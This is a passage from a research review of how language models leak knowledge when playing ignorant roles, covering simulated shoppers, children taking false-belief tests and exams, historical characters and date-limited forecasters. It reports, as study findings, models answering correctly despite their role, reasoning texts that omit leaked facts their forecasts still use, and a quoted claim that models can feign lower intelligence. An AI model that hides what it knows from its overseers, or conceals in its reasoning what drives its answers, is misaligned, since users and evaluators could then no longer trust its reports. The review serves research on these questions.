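The personas rated how safe the chemicals were to use around the home, which is what the documented facts are about. They rated hazardous chemicals as less safe than invented ones, even though they had supposedly never heard of either. For brands, they rated how likely they were to buy from the company. They preferred real companies to invented names even when the real company had a bad record, perhaps because the invented name belongs to no company. An equal mix of chemicals and brands would give an average unfavourable difference of (−0.565 + 0.631) / 2, or about +0.03, and the leakage would seem to have vanished.

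The split into F and S assumes that good and bad facts have equally large effects, which may be wrong. If familiarity had no effect on the ratings of household chemicals, and bad facts counted about twice as much as good ones, the two differences would be the same as observed. The negative F is therefore weak evidence that familiarity made real chemicals seem less safe. The change of sign between chemicals and brands doesn't depend on this assumption, but its cause is uncertain. Lee and colleagues grouped the items by type of question only after seeing that the average was near zero. Each kind of item also came with its own question, so the cause could be the wording of the question or the items themselves.

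Comparing simulated results with real survey totals can miss such errors for the same reason, since a bias that raises some ratings and lowers others may leave the total about right. Totals can also hide a failure to reproduce the combinations of answers that real respondents give. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated samples cover these combinations. In its main tests, every model did worse than a baseline that drew the answer to each question independently, and the usual question-by-question measures did not detect the problem.

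### Whether the twins are a fair comparison

The conclusion that knowledge leaked depends on how well the twins match the real names. A shopper who has never heard of psyllium husk knows what a husk is and may guess that the product is a plant fibre. "Humb" offers no such clue. She might therefore rate the husk higher just because she knows ordinary English, and a persona that does the same has kept to its description.

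Names can influence people's ratings even when there is nothing to know about the thing named. In *If it's difficult to pronounce, it must be risky* (2009), people rated supposed food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* later failed to reproduce the effect with a new sample of names and concluded that it depended strongly on which names were chosen. Lee and colleagues used only one twin for each item, so an odd name could distort the result for that pair.

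Their own checks show that the matching was imperfect. They measured how well token counts distinguish real names from invented ones, where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The target was below 0.60, but the full set of candidates scored 0.602 with the method for OpenAI's models and 0.646 with the one for Google's. The invented names also had some positive or negative connotations. With no persona, the models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than those of unfavourable ones.

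A general preference for real-looking names can't explain the results for household chemicals, because it would raise the ratings of hazardous chemicals too. But the experiment can't rule out that a real chemical's name contains a part that sounds dangerous to anyone and is missing from its twin's name.

Lee and colleagues screened the twins using the models' own claims about what they recognised, but the study's main finding is that such claims are an insufficient check. The screening may also have made the twins too strange, because the models claimed to recognise 60% of the invented candidates and the final twins all came from the remaining 40%. The researchers screened the real items for obscurity too, but less strictly. Without the explicit statement, the low-knowledge personas still claimed to know 14.3% of the favourable real items. This imbalance could have widened the difference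 in ratings, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. When the researchers divided the twins into quarters by plausibility, the difference was at least 0.290 points in every quarter.

The study's authors all work for Dalpha, a company that builds AI agents for businesses and announced seven marketing agents in 2025. They declare no other funding and no competing interests. A finding that simulated customers are unreliable does not obviously help such a company sell its products, but independent researchers should repeat the experiment, preferably with several twins per item and with models that were not used in the screening.

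Lee and colleagues recommend adding invented twins to any synthetic survey and comparing the ratings separately for each type of question. This needs no human respondents, but without them nobody can tell whether the leakage makes a survey's results too favourable or too harsh. They did not measure how people who had not heard of the real items would rate the same pairs. Any preference these people had for psyllium husk over psyllyer humb would show how much of the 0.324 points comes from the names alone.

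## Simulated children and students who solve problems beyond their level

Researchers have a better idea of what a character should not know when the character is a child, because psychologists have recorded the ages at which children acquire many skills, and schools write exams for each stage of education. Simulated pupils also have practical uses. Trainee teachers can practise on them, developers can test tutoring programs on them, and exam writers could use them to estimate how hard a question is without paying for a trial with real pupils.

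Two studies of models playing children seem to disagree. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) reports that younger simulated children reasoned less well than older ones, as is true of real children. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answered exam questions about equally well whether they were playing a kindergartener or a university teacher.

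### False-belief tests with simulated children

Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation contained one of two standard tests of whether a child understands that other people can believe something false.

In the change-of-location task, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes to the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the move. Three-year-olds often fail this test, and most children pass it from about four. In the unexpected-content task, the child looks into a candy box and finds pencils. The parent closes the box and asks what the child's twin sister will think is inside.

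The researchers wrote the parent's lines, and the model wrote each of the child's replies. They used three kinds of prompt:

- The plain prompt introduced the text as a transcript of a conversation between, for example, a three-year-old child and her mother.
- The expert prompt first asked the model to explain, as a specialist in child development, how children's understanding of other minds changes with age. The model then continued the transcript.
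- The corpus prompt never stated the child's age. It began with about 100 turns of real conversation with a child, taken from CHILDES, a collection of recorded child speech.

Overall, accuracy rose with simulated age, and the simulated six-year-olds mostly answered correctly. This happened even with the corpus prompt, where the model had to infer the child's age from the transcript and apply it to a puzzle the transcript didn't mention. GPT-4's answers were most realistic with the expert prompt, while GPT-3.5-turbo's were most realistic with the other two.

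The simulated children's language also became more complex with age. Milička and colleagues measured the length of the replies and how far a compression program could shrink them, since repetitive text shrinks more. Complexity rose noticeably between simulated ages one and two, then levelled off. Real children go on to form complex sentences at about four and tell short stories after five. The test may partly explain this difference, because a question about where Maxi will look doesn't call for a long reply.

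GPT-4 differed most clearly from real children on the change-of-location task, where its accuracy was high even when it played one-year-olds. Some of the simulated one-year-olds repeated syllables as infants do. One answered the question about Maxi with "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a very young child but is correct.

The scoring makes the youngest simulated children look more capable than they were. Milička and colleagues calculated accuracy only from replies that gave either the right answer or the typical wrong one. They counted "I don't know" and irrelevant replies separately, and GPT-4 gave these mainly when it played one-year-olds. If eight out of ten simulated one-year-olds babbled and the other two answered correctly, the accuracy for that age would be 100%.

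A model can also answer correctly because it tries to give a wrong answer and fails. With the expert prompt, a simulated two-year-old gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!" In a note, the model reasoned that a child of two doesn't understand what Maxi has missed and would therefore name the cupboard. But a child who didn't understand would name the drawer. The model had described the theory correctly beforehand, but then incorrectly worked out which answer the child would give.

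Both tasks are famous, and Milička and colleagues think the models' training data probably included them and the ages at which children pass them. So the models may have been reproducing published findings, as the digital twins apparently did with the classic default-effect experiment. That would still be a kind of imitation, but it would not show that the models could predict how a four-year-old would do on an unfamiliar problem.

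### What "downplay" means

In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) calls the title of the 2024 study a "semantic shortcut" for the claim that people can use a model to simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. He rejects the reading, which the title could suggest, that the model is an agent that hides its abilities. He argues that saying "large language models cannot" do something likewise means only that nobody has yet found an entity based on the model that can.

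His co-author Anna Marklová put it more strongly, telling PsyPost that the models are "capable of feigning lower intelligence than they possess" and that people may underestimate them for a long time as a result (Dolan, 2024, *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds*). The experiment supports Milička's more cautious wording, because a model can predict a three-year-old's answer without pretending anything. Marklová's warning about underestimation applies whether or not the model is pretending.

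### Exam questions in six roles

Sarapat and colleagues collected 1,568 four-option multiple-choice questions, 392 at each of four levels. The elementary, intermediate and high school questions came from New York State exams, and the rest came from A-levels, the exams that British pupils take at about 18. Despite the paper's title, none of the exams was in calculus. The A-level questions covered accounting, chemistry, economics and physics, and the most advanced mathematics exam was Algebra II.

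The models played a kindergartener, a primary, middle or high school pupil, a college student, or a university teacher. Each role has a highest level of question it should be able to handle. *In-role accuracy* is the share of correct answers on questions up to that level, and *above-role accuracy* is the share on harder questions. For a middle school pupil, the elementary and intermediate questions are in-role and the other two levels are above-role. Every question is above-role for a kindergartener, and none is for a college student or teacher.

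The researchers tested three small models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think. All three are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When given no role to play, they answered 89.0%, 91.6% and 85.9% of the questions correctly.

The table shows above-role accuracy under each prompt, averaged over the roles, with in-role accuracy in brackets.

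| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.844 (0.912) | 0.898 (0.931) | 0.811 (0.881) |
| Description of the role's abilities and style | 0.830 (0.910) | 0.873 (0.926) | 0.808 (0.881) |
| Sample reasoning that says to guess at random on hard questions | 0.667 (0.896) | 0.733 (0.881) | 0.786 (0.877) |
| Ban on knowledge beyond the role | 0.519 (0.874) | 0.651 (0.927) | 0.805 (0.887) |
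| Instruction to answer "idk" beyond the role | 0.372 (0.788) | 0.434 (0.920) | 0.802 (0.878) |
| "idk" instruction and a summary of what the role knows | 0.555 (0.896) | 0.696 (0.924) | 0.815 (0.881) |
| Prefilled reminder | 0.498 (0.870) | 0.527 (0.873) | 0.249 (0.511) |
| Prefilled reminder and a summary of what the role knows | 0.568 (0.879) | 0.464 (0.879) | 0.373 (0.684) |

The plain prompt, a single sentence such as "You are a kindergarten student," had almost no effect on accuracy. As kindergarteners, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo answered 77%, 86% and 73% of the A-level questions correctly. Sarapat and colleagues also tried the plain prompt on two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, whose accuracy hardly varied with the role either.

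The prompt with sample reasoning included an instruction to pick an option at random whenever a question was too hard for the role. If the models had always done this, their accuracy on those questions would have been about 25%, but it was between 67% and 79%. If each model guessed on some of these questions and answered the rest as accurately as it did under the plain prompt, then Gemma guessed on about 30% of them, Qwen on 25% and OLMo on 4%.

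Telling the models to answer "idk" worked much better for Gemma and Qwen. It lowered Gemma's above-role accuracy by 0.472 and Qwen's by 0.464. Gemma's in-role accuracy fell by 0.124 and Qwen's by only 0.011. Sarapat and colleagues write in their introduction that more detailed prompts reduced the mismatch by at most 0.025, but in their results this holds only for the description prompt and for OLMo.

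Ordinary prompts had no effect on OLMo, and the researchers report that it rarely mentioned its role while reasoning. They therefore wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. The opening stated the model's role and that it would not try to understand questions beyond that role. Combined with strict instructions, this opening reduced accuracy on such questions by 0.346 for Gemma, 0.371 for Qwen and 0.562 for OLMo.

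The reminder also reduced OLMo's in-role accuracy by 0.370, so OLMo correctly answered barely half of the questions its characters should have been able to answer. Adding a summary of what the role knows restored some of this accuracy but also some of the leakage. For Gemma and Qwen, the reminder was less effective than the simple "idk" instruction. Since the reminder's instructions also told the models to say they didn't know, the experiment doesn't show how much the prefilled opening contributed.

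### A real child would guess

Sarapat and colleagues treat lower accuracy on questions above the character's level as better, but a faithful imitation would still get some of them right. A kindergartener who picks one of four options at random is right about 25% of the time. With the reminder, the simulated kindergarteners got only 2%, 6% and 5% of the A-level questions right, because the models often refused to choose an option and refusals were scored as wrong. When asked about a factor of a polynomial, Qwen's kindergartener said the question was too hard and gave no answer. A five-year-old might well say that, but a child told to answer every question would sometimes guess correctly.

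Older pupils will also know some of the answers above their level. If a pupil knows 20% of the harder material and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

Gemma's 0.372 under the "idk" instruction is close to this, but a model can reach the same figure by answering some questions well and refusing the others. The benchmark also treats a perfect in-role score as ideal, although real pupils make plenty of mistakes on exams for their own grade. Without answers from real pupils, the benchmark can detect leakage but can't show that a simulation is realistic.

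### Comparisons with real pupils

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* does include real students' answers, from 2,359 Norwegian pupils who took reading tests. Balog and Bakken asked six models to play fifth-graders, and the models scored almost perfectly even though the prompt said the student might not always be right. Random guessing would have averaged 37.8%, well below the real pupils' average, but its spread of scores was closer to theirs than any model's was.

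Lowering simulated pupils' average score is easy. Balog and Bakken did it by randomly turning correct answers into wrong ones until the average matched that of real pupils. But the simulated pupils then missed arbitrary questions, and how often they missed a question had almost no correlation with its real difficulty.

A better method limited the model's information by having it extract up to four facts from the text, then answer using only those facts. For Llama 3.3, this reduced the difference between the simulated and real average scores from 27.9 to 3.7 percentage points. But the simulated children still found different questions hard than the real pupils did. The correlation between question difficulty for the two groups rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils.

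Using a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *HACHIMI-II* that role-play can also make pupils too weak. On mathematics questions for Chinese third-graders, the role-played pupils scored about 50% and the real ones 83%. On the science section of a Brazilian school exam, the role-played pupils scored about 82% and the real ones 39%. The model gave nearly every pupil in a dataset the same ability, which bore little relation to the real pupils' ability.

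Jiang and colleagues replaced role-play with prediction. Their program uses a pupil's earlier answers to describe the pupil in the third person, then has the model predict what the pupil can do and where the pupil will go wrong on the next question. It turns this prediction into limits on the answer, such as allowing only a single step of reasoning. They argue that predicting a weak pupil lets the model use its knowledge, which it would have to hold back if it acted as one. The actress in Yudkowsky's argument likewise needs to understand a person's errors to perform them.

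In one question from their study, a walker covers 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12, since the outward walk takes longer. The program predicted that one pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, while all three role-play methods answered 12. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the dataset doesn't record what the pupil answered.

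The average scores from this method were 82.8% for the Chinese pupils and 38.4% for the Brazilian ones, very close to the real averages. Its predictions for single questions matched the real pupils' results on 75% of the Chinese questions, less than the 83% that would match if every answer were predicted to be correct. The method was much better at separating strong pupils from weak ones.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the errors themselves, using real tutoring conversations. A judge model classified each error by the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution where it occurred, and its cause. The new method reproduced real errors in all three respects 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best role-play method. The judge model's classifications matched those of human annotators only moderately well, although the annotators also disagreed with each other. The third-person framing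 may not explain the improvement, since the method also adds a separate prediction step and enforced limits. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to predicting what the pupil will do.

Information about typical errors can help too. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced an unrealistic mix of programming bugs without guidance, but did better when researchers told it which errors students commonly make and how often.

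### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. GPT-4 already showed leakage in 2024, and Gemma and Qwen did become weaker in 2026 when the instructions were strict enough. However, a one-line description of a child changed the answers in the older study, while a one-line role had almost no effect in the newer one.

Task format probably explains part of this. Milička and colleagues asked the models to continue a conversation, in which any reply was possible and a child's confusion would be natural. The models in the newer study received an exam question and had to end with an answer letter. In text, exam questions are usually followed by the right answer, as are the general-knowledge questions that simulated adults answered too well. Models have also been trained on a lot of text about how three-year-olds respond to the Maxi story, but probably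 none about how kindergarteners respond to A-level chemistry. Format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5-turbo when simulating a one-year-old on the same change-of-location task.

Newer models are also more capable, and a model that can't solve a problem will look more like a child. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated school classes answering 631 mathematics questions from a US national test. Gemma models, which were fairly weak at mathematics, predicted best which questions real pupils would find hard. But being weak at mathematics isn't enough to make a model predict well. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B solved 81% and 83% of the questions on their own, yet for eighth-graders the correlation with real results was 0.44 for Llama and 0.72 for Gemma. Balog and Bakken's results also include GPT-4o-mini and Llama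 3.3, both from 2024, so leakage this strong predates the models of 2026.

Those two models are also evidence that leakage doesn't require visible reasoning, since neither is a reasoning model. Reasoning may still make leakage worse, because a model that has already written down the correct solution has to ignore it to give a child's answer. To test this, researchers could switch off the reasoning mode in Gemma and Qwen and repeat the exam with the same roles.

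Sarapat and colleagues print one of Qwen's reasoning texts in full. Qwen was playing a kindergartener and had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. It wrote that a kindergartener could not understand the polynomial and might say "I don't know". It then concluded that prompts like this usually call for the correct solution in the character's voice. It substituted −2 for x, got zero, chose x + 2, and wrote a cheerful explanation about a puzzle.

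This is a single example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer. But it suggests that the assistant was playing the child and interpreted the role as an instruction about style. The instruction was ambiguous, since a user who asks a kindergartener for a factor of a polynomial may well want the factor. The "idk" prompt made the intention clearer, which may be why it worked for Gemma and Qwen.

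### Training that rewards correct answers

Milička and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the young children GPT-4 simulated too accurate. Aher and colleagues had suspected the same of simulated adults. There is a more detailed argument for why such training might weaken the limits of every character.

The problem begins with ordinary text, where a character's knowledge only imperfectly limits what the character says. Suppose a story mentions a burglar hiding in the pantry, and the owner of the house then says she will fetch some jam. She doesn't know about the burglar, but the author has her say this because he is there. A predictor can therefore forecast her words better by using a fact she doesn't know. Since writers tend to leave out irrelevant details, information that the speaker lacks will often help a predictor.

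Training on questions and answers then adds a stronger pressure to answer correctly. If a simulated twelve-year-old is right 30% of the time, next-token training pushes the network to give the right answer a probability of 30%. If the developer instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward equals the probability of a right answer, so the network does best by always being right, whatever the child's age. A network that answers "I don't know" because the character would not know loses the reward whenever it could have produced the answer. It may learn that every speaker knows whatever the network can answer.

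Developers also train models to admit ignorance, but this may not restore a simulated child's limits, because it mainly teaches the assistant to say "I don't know" when the predictor lacks the answer. The child has to say it even when the predictor could answer correctly.

The argument depends on how the training generalises. Developers mostly reward correct answers from the assistant, and rarely reward them from characters who ought to be ignorant. A network could learn to make the assistant answer correctly and still play an ignorant child well. Its behaviour would then depend on whether the prompt led it to simulate the child directly or to simulate the assistant playing a child.

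Some evidence fits the argument. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven fine-tuned models playing pupils with a particular misconception. A realistic pupil should correct the mistake more readily when the feedback addresses the misconception than when it doesn't. The models gave up their wrong answers at nearly the same high rate whatever the feedback. The cause could be training for correctness, or a habit of treating any feedback as a request for a different answer.

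Jiang and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the argument, that rewards for correctness make every character as capable as the network. The role-played third-graders scored far below the real ones. When the researchers asked the same fine-tuned model to forecast the pupils' behaviour instead, it predicted average scores accurately. The model had evidently kept much of its information about what pupils get wrong, but used it poorly when role-playing them.

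A direct test would compare three versions of one model: the base model, the model after it has learned to follow instructions, and the model after further training that rewards correct answers. Each version would continue the same transcripts, in which either a child or an expert answers questions that real children have also answered. If the argument is right, the difference between the child's score and the expert's should shrink most in the last stage of training. Each version needs an expert's score because a base model that can't solve the problems would otherwise seem to be imitating the child.

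Researchers should also train a second copy from the same starting point, with the same questions and amount of training, but reward it for giving the answers that real children gave. If the difference shrank only in the copy rewarded for correct answers, the reward would be the likely cause. If it shrank equally in both, the cause would be something else about the extra training.

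## Characters and forecasters told not to know the future

A researcher needs data on real nine-year-olds to judge what a simulated one shouldn't know. The judgment is much easier when the character has a cutoff date, because the character shouldn't know about anything that came later. Beethoven died in 1827, so a simulated Beethoven shouldn't know how to write a computer program. Researchers have used dates to score leakage in historical and fictional characters, and in forecasters who must predict an event that the model has already read about.

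### Training a character to be puzzled

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term *character hallucination* for cases where a character shows knowledge that doesn't fit their identity or era. A hallucination is usually something a model makes up, but a character hallucination can be a true statement that the character could not have known.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA 7B for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Hermione Granger. They used GPT-3.5 to turn a profile of each character into more than a thousand invented scenes from the character's life. They also included fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which somebody keeps asking about things the character could not know and the character reacts with confusion.

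They then asked several simulated Beethovens how to write quicksort, a standard sorting method, in Python. The one trained without protective scenes answered the question, while the one trained with them said he didn't understand it. ChatGPT, which had only a description of Beethoven in its prompt, claimed not to know Python but then compared arranging the notes in a piece of music to arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm.

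Shao and colleagues describe this training as forgetting, but they also write that the characters are "pretending to be unaware", which seems more accurate. A small number of scenes can teach a network when to act confused, and the experiment did not test whether the same network could still write the program when playing a different character. The evidence is also limited because it consists of selected examples and ratings by GPT-3.5.

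### Questions from later in the same story

Beethoven obviously wouldn't know Python. A character halfway through a series of novels is harder to play, because the model has to track which events come later. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,895 questions about 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

GPT-4 Turbo extracted scenes from the books and summarised each in a sentence. Many of the questions combined one of these summaries with a template like "Tell me your feelings when …", and each question addressed a character at a fixed point in the story. For example, Harry Potter flies to school in an enchanted car at the start of his second year. If an interviewer asks him about this during his first year, he should have no idea what the interviewer means.

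The prompt stated the point in the story and told the model not to mention anything later. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, using a note on what the character should know at that point. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers to two kinds of question, from a sample of 600. The "with help" columns show the results of a method called Narrative-Experts.

| Model | Future events | Future events, with help | Past events the character took part in | Past events, with help |
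|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 55.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 | 47.5 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 94.5 | 90.0 | 83.0 |

Without help, all four models failed on more than half of the questions about the future. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its score only from 46.5% to 48.5%. Giving it relevant passages from the books lowered its score to 33.5%, because some came from later in the story.

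Narrative-Experts has the model identify the book and chapter a question refers to before it answers in character. If that chapter comes after the character's point in the story, the program adds this fact to the prompt, with an instruction not to answer. The large improvement in the two GPT-4 models suggests that they could usually tell when an event took place but did not use this knowledge when answering in character. GPT-3.5 and Mistral improved much less, perhaps because they placed events less accurately or did not follow the instruction. The method also made GPT-4o's characters more likely to fail to remember events they had taken part in.

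### Newer models

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and more recent models are much better at avoiding obvious anachronisms. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing 20 historical characters yes-or-no questions such as "Do you know what a smartphone is?" In a separate run, they asked what the character usually does when the smartphone's battery dies, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of five possible answers. In 65.0% of cases, GPT-4o's characters denied knowing the modern thing but chose one of the other four answers, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

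The models did far worse on questions about particular people or fictional characters from a later time. A simulated Shakespeare might deny knowing Beth Harmon, the heroine of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly name the man who taught her chess. On these questions, the same measure was 78.0% for GPT-4o, 87.8% for GPT-5.5 and 55.6% for Gemini.

The measure counts any answer as a failure, even a wrong one, so it understates the difference between the two GPT models. On the 732 questions of this kind, GPT-4o's characters denied knowing the person and then gave the true answer 60 times, while GPT-5.5's did so 519 times. In 510 of those 519 cases, GPT-5.5 also answered correctly when it played the person in question, so it evidently knew the fact. Most of GPT-4o's failures were therefore wrong answers, while most of GPT-5.5's were leakage.

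The results for smartphones and Beth Harmon may differ because of the form of the question. A man without a smartphone has no habits to report, but the name of Harmon's teacher is trivia with one right answer. GPT-5.5 may be treating the question about her teacher as an exam question, as smaller models did when they played kindergarteners.

A low rate of leakage in one test may also depend on how the prompt is laid out. For *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes in which the prompt contained a fact that the character could not have heard, seen or understood. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract the cases where a character named the right fact by luck. In one test, where the fact was in speech the character could not hear, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rate was zero. It rose to 21 percentage points when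 Zhang changed the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question. For Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B, changing the layout alone raised the rate from 0 to 62 points. Four of the six proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all the changes.

Zhang found that the reliable solution was to remove the hidden fact from the prompt and leave only what the character could observe. Across 11 open-weight models, this reduced the average rate from 60.7 points to zero.

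*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to eight novels. Its program gives the model only the memories and facts that a character would have at that point in the story. The program correctly declined 81.2% of questions about things the character could not know, compared with 38.2% for a model prompted without these memories. It also answered 68.1% of the questions the character should be able to answer, compared with 36.4%. Both measures are needed because a character who refused every question would get a perfect score on the first. Without the store of facts, the program declined 93.1% of the questions it should decline but answered only 10.8% of those it should answer.

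The remaining failures may come from errors in the selected memories or from the model having read the novel in training. Deleting facts from the prompt doesn't remove the plot from the model's weights, and the same problem arises in forecasting.

### Why researchers ask forecasters to forget

The most reliable way to measure how well a model forecasts is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet, then wait. This can take months or years, and by then newer models may have replaced the one being tested. Asking about past events gives an immediate result, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. A forecast that benefits from that information has *lookahead bias*.

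Researchers can avoid the bias by using only events after the model's training data ends. However, the newest models have the fewest such events because their data is the most recent, and a fair comparison of several models needs events later than all of their cutoffs. Some researchers have therefore used older events and told the model to rely only on what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *simulated ignorance*. *True ignorance* means that the training data ended before the event.

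A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Suppose a researcher asks a model, as if it were January 2023, whether a dock strike will end by June. Without knowing the outcome, the model would say 50%. But it has read that the strike ended, and despite the instruction it says 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The leak changes the score from

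(0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

to

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

Now suppose the same thing happens on every question, so that the model says 70% for events that happened and 30% for events that did not. Its average score is 0.09. An honest forecaster who says 70% and is right 70% of the time would score

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

An honest forecaster who was equally confident on every question would have to say 90% and be right 90% of the time to score 0.09. The model therefore appears to be an excellent forecaster, but on real future events, without the leak, it would do no better than a coin toss and its score would return to 0.25.

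None of these forecasts looks suspicious on its own, but in this simple case a tester could detect the leak by noticing that every event forecast at 70% happened. The pattern would be harder to see if the leak were large on some questions and absent on others.

### Simulated and true ignorance compared

Li and colleagues tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. They say 201 of the questions were settled before every model's training cutoff, and up to 276 were settled after every model's cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

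Without the instruction, the average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and about 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

The newer questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at early predictions by human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The small difference is some evidence that the newer questions were not much harder, but it isn't conclusive, because the human forecasters could use the news available when each question opened, whereas the models had to pretend that it was January 2023, which was further from the newer events than from the older ones.

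A second check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions, all from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most or all of this period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. DeepSeek did better only on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data, which is strong evidence of leakage.

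Step-by-step reasoning did not narrow the gap under the date instruction. For the three models trained to reason at length, the gap was 0.086 when they answered directly and 0.097 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For the other six models, it was 0.064 and 0.067. Without the date instruction, step-by-step reasoning did narrow the gap, but partly because it made the models worse on events they had read about.

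The written reasoning seldom revealed the leak. Under the date instruction, an automated check found no explicit reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning texts. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a country would join NATO in 2023 and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. The models usually left such facts out of their reasoning, but their forecasts still benefited from them, much as the simulated shoppers denied knowing a supplement but rated it above its invented counterpart.

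Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to justify an answer they already remember, but they did not test this. The larger gap in those three models could also mean that the models remember more about past events.

Better prompts may reduce the leakage further. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that date instructions have both potential and limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall outperformed both direct answers and step-by-step prompting across three models, with the largest gains on questions where the forbidden knowledge was only causally related to the answer. But outperforming other prompts doesn't show that the forecasts are as uncertain as those of a model that never read the outcome.

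An ideal predictor could imitate the ignorance of a real survey respondent or of someone writing in January 2023. But a prompt telling the model to ignore everything after that date was obviously written later, so the model may predict what someone would write if they knew the outcome and were pretending not to.

### Training only on text from before a date

The alternative is to train a model that never sees the later text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 can't report an event from 2016, even if nobody knows when its author wrote it.

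Teaching these models to follow instructions could have brought the later knowledge back, because people or recent models write most of the example answers used for this. Yan and colleagues therefore made about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's pages. A recent DeepSeek model wrote the pairs, but it was allowed to use only content from the source page and a fixed list of words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule. The DeepSeek model still chose what to ask about, so its questions might reflect a little hindsight.

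Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't change its weights, so its knowledge of those events can still affect a forecast. A date-limited model never learned about them, so no prompt can bring that knowledge out. Yan and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how well each model predicted text from different years, and found that its predictions began to get worse at its own cutoff.

The main drawback is that the models are weak by current standards. Each has only 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They did about as well as other open models of their size, but the 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, an academic test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Each training run took about 2,000 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors, and a different cutoff requires a new run.

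Because of this weakness, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on how much of an outcome can be predicted without leakage. A stronger model with the same cutoff might predict more.

Researchers can also use date-limited models to measure lookahead bias. Yan and colleagues had their models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated trading on the answers. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.20 when they used only models trained before each headline appeared, and 3.65 when they used the 2024 model for every year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) had earlier called the bias in a similar task "modest" in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Models may remember a single share's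 next-day price much less well than an election result, which would fit the small gap that Li and colleagues found for business questions.

Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can add this kind of ignorance to a model that has already been trained on later events. Testing a date-limited model therefore can't show how well GPT-5.1 forecasts. To measure that, Li and colleagues recommend using only events after the cutoffs of all the models tested.

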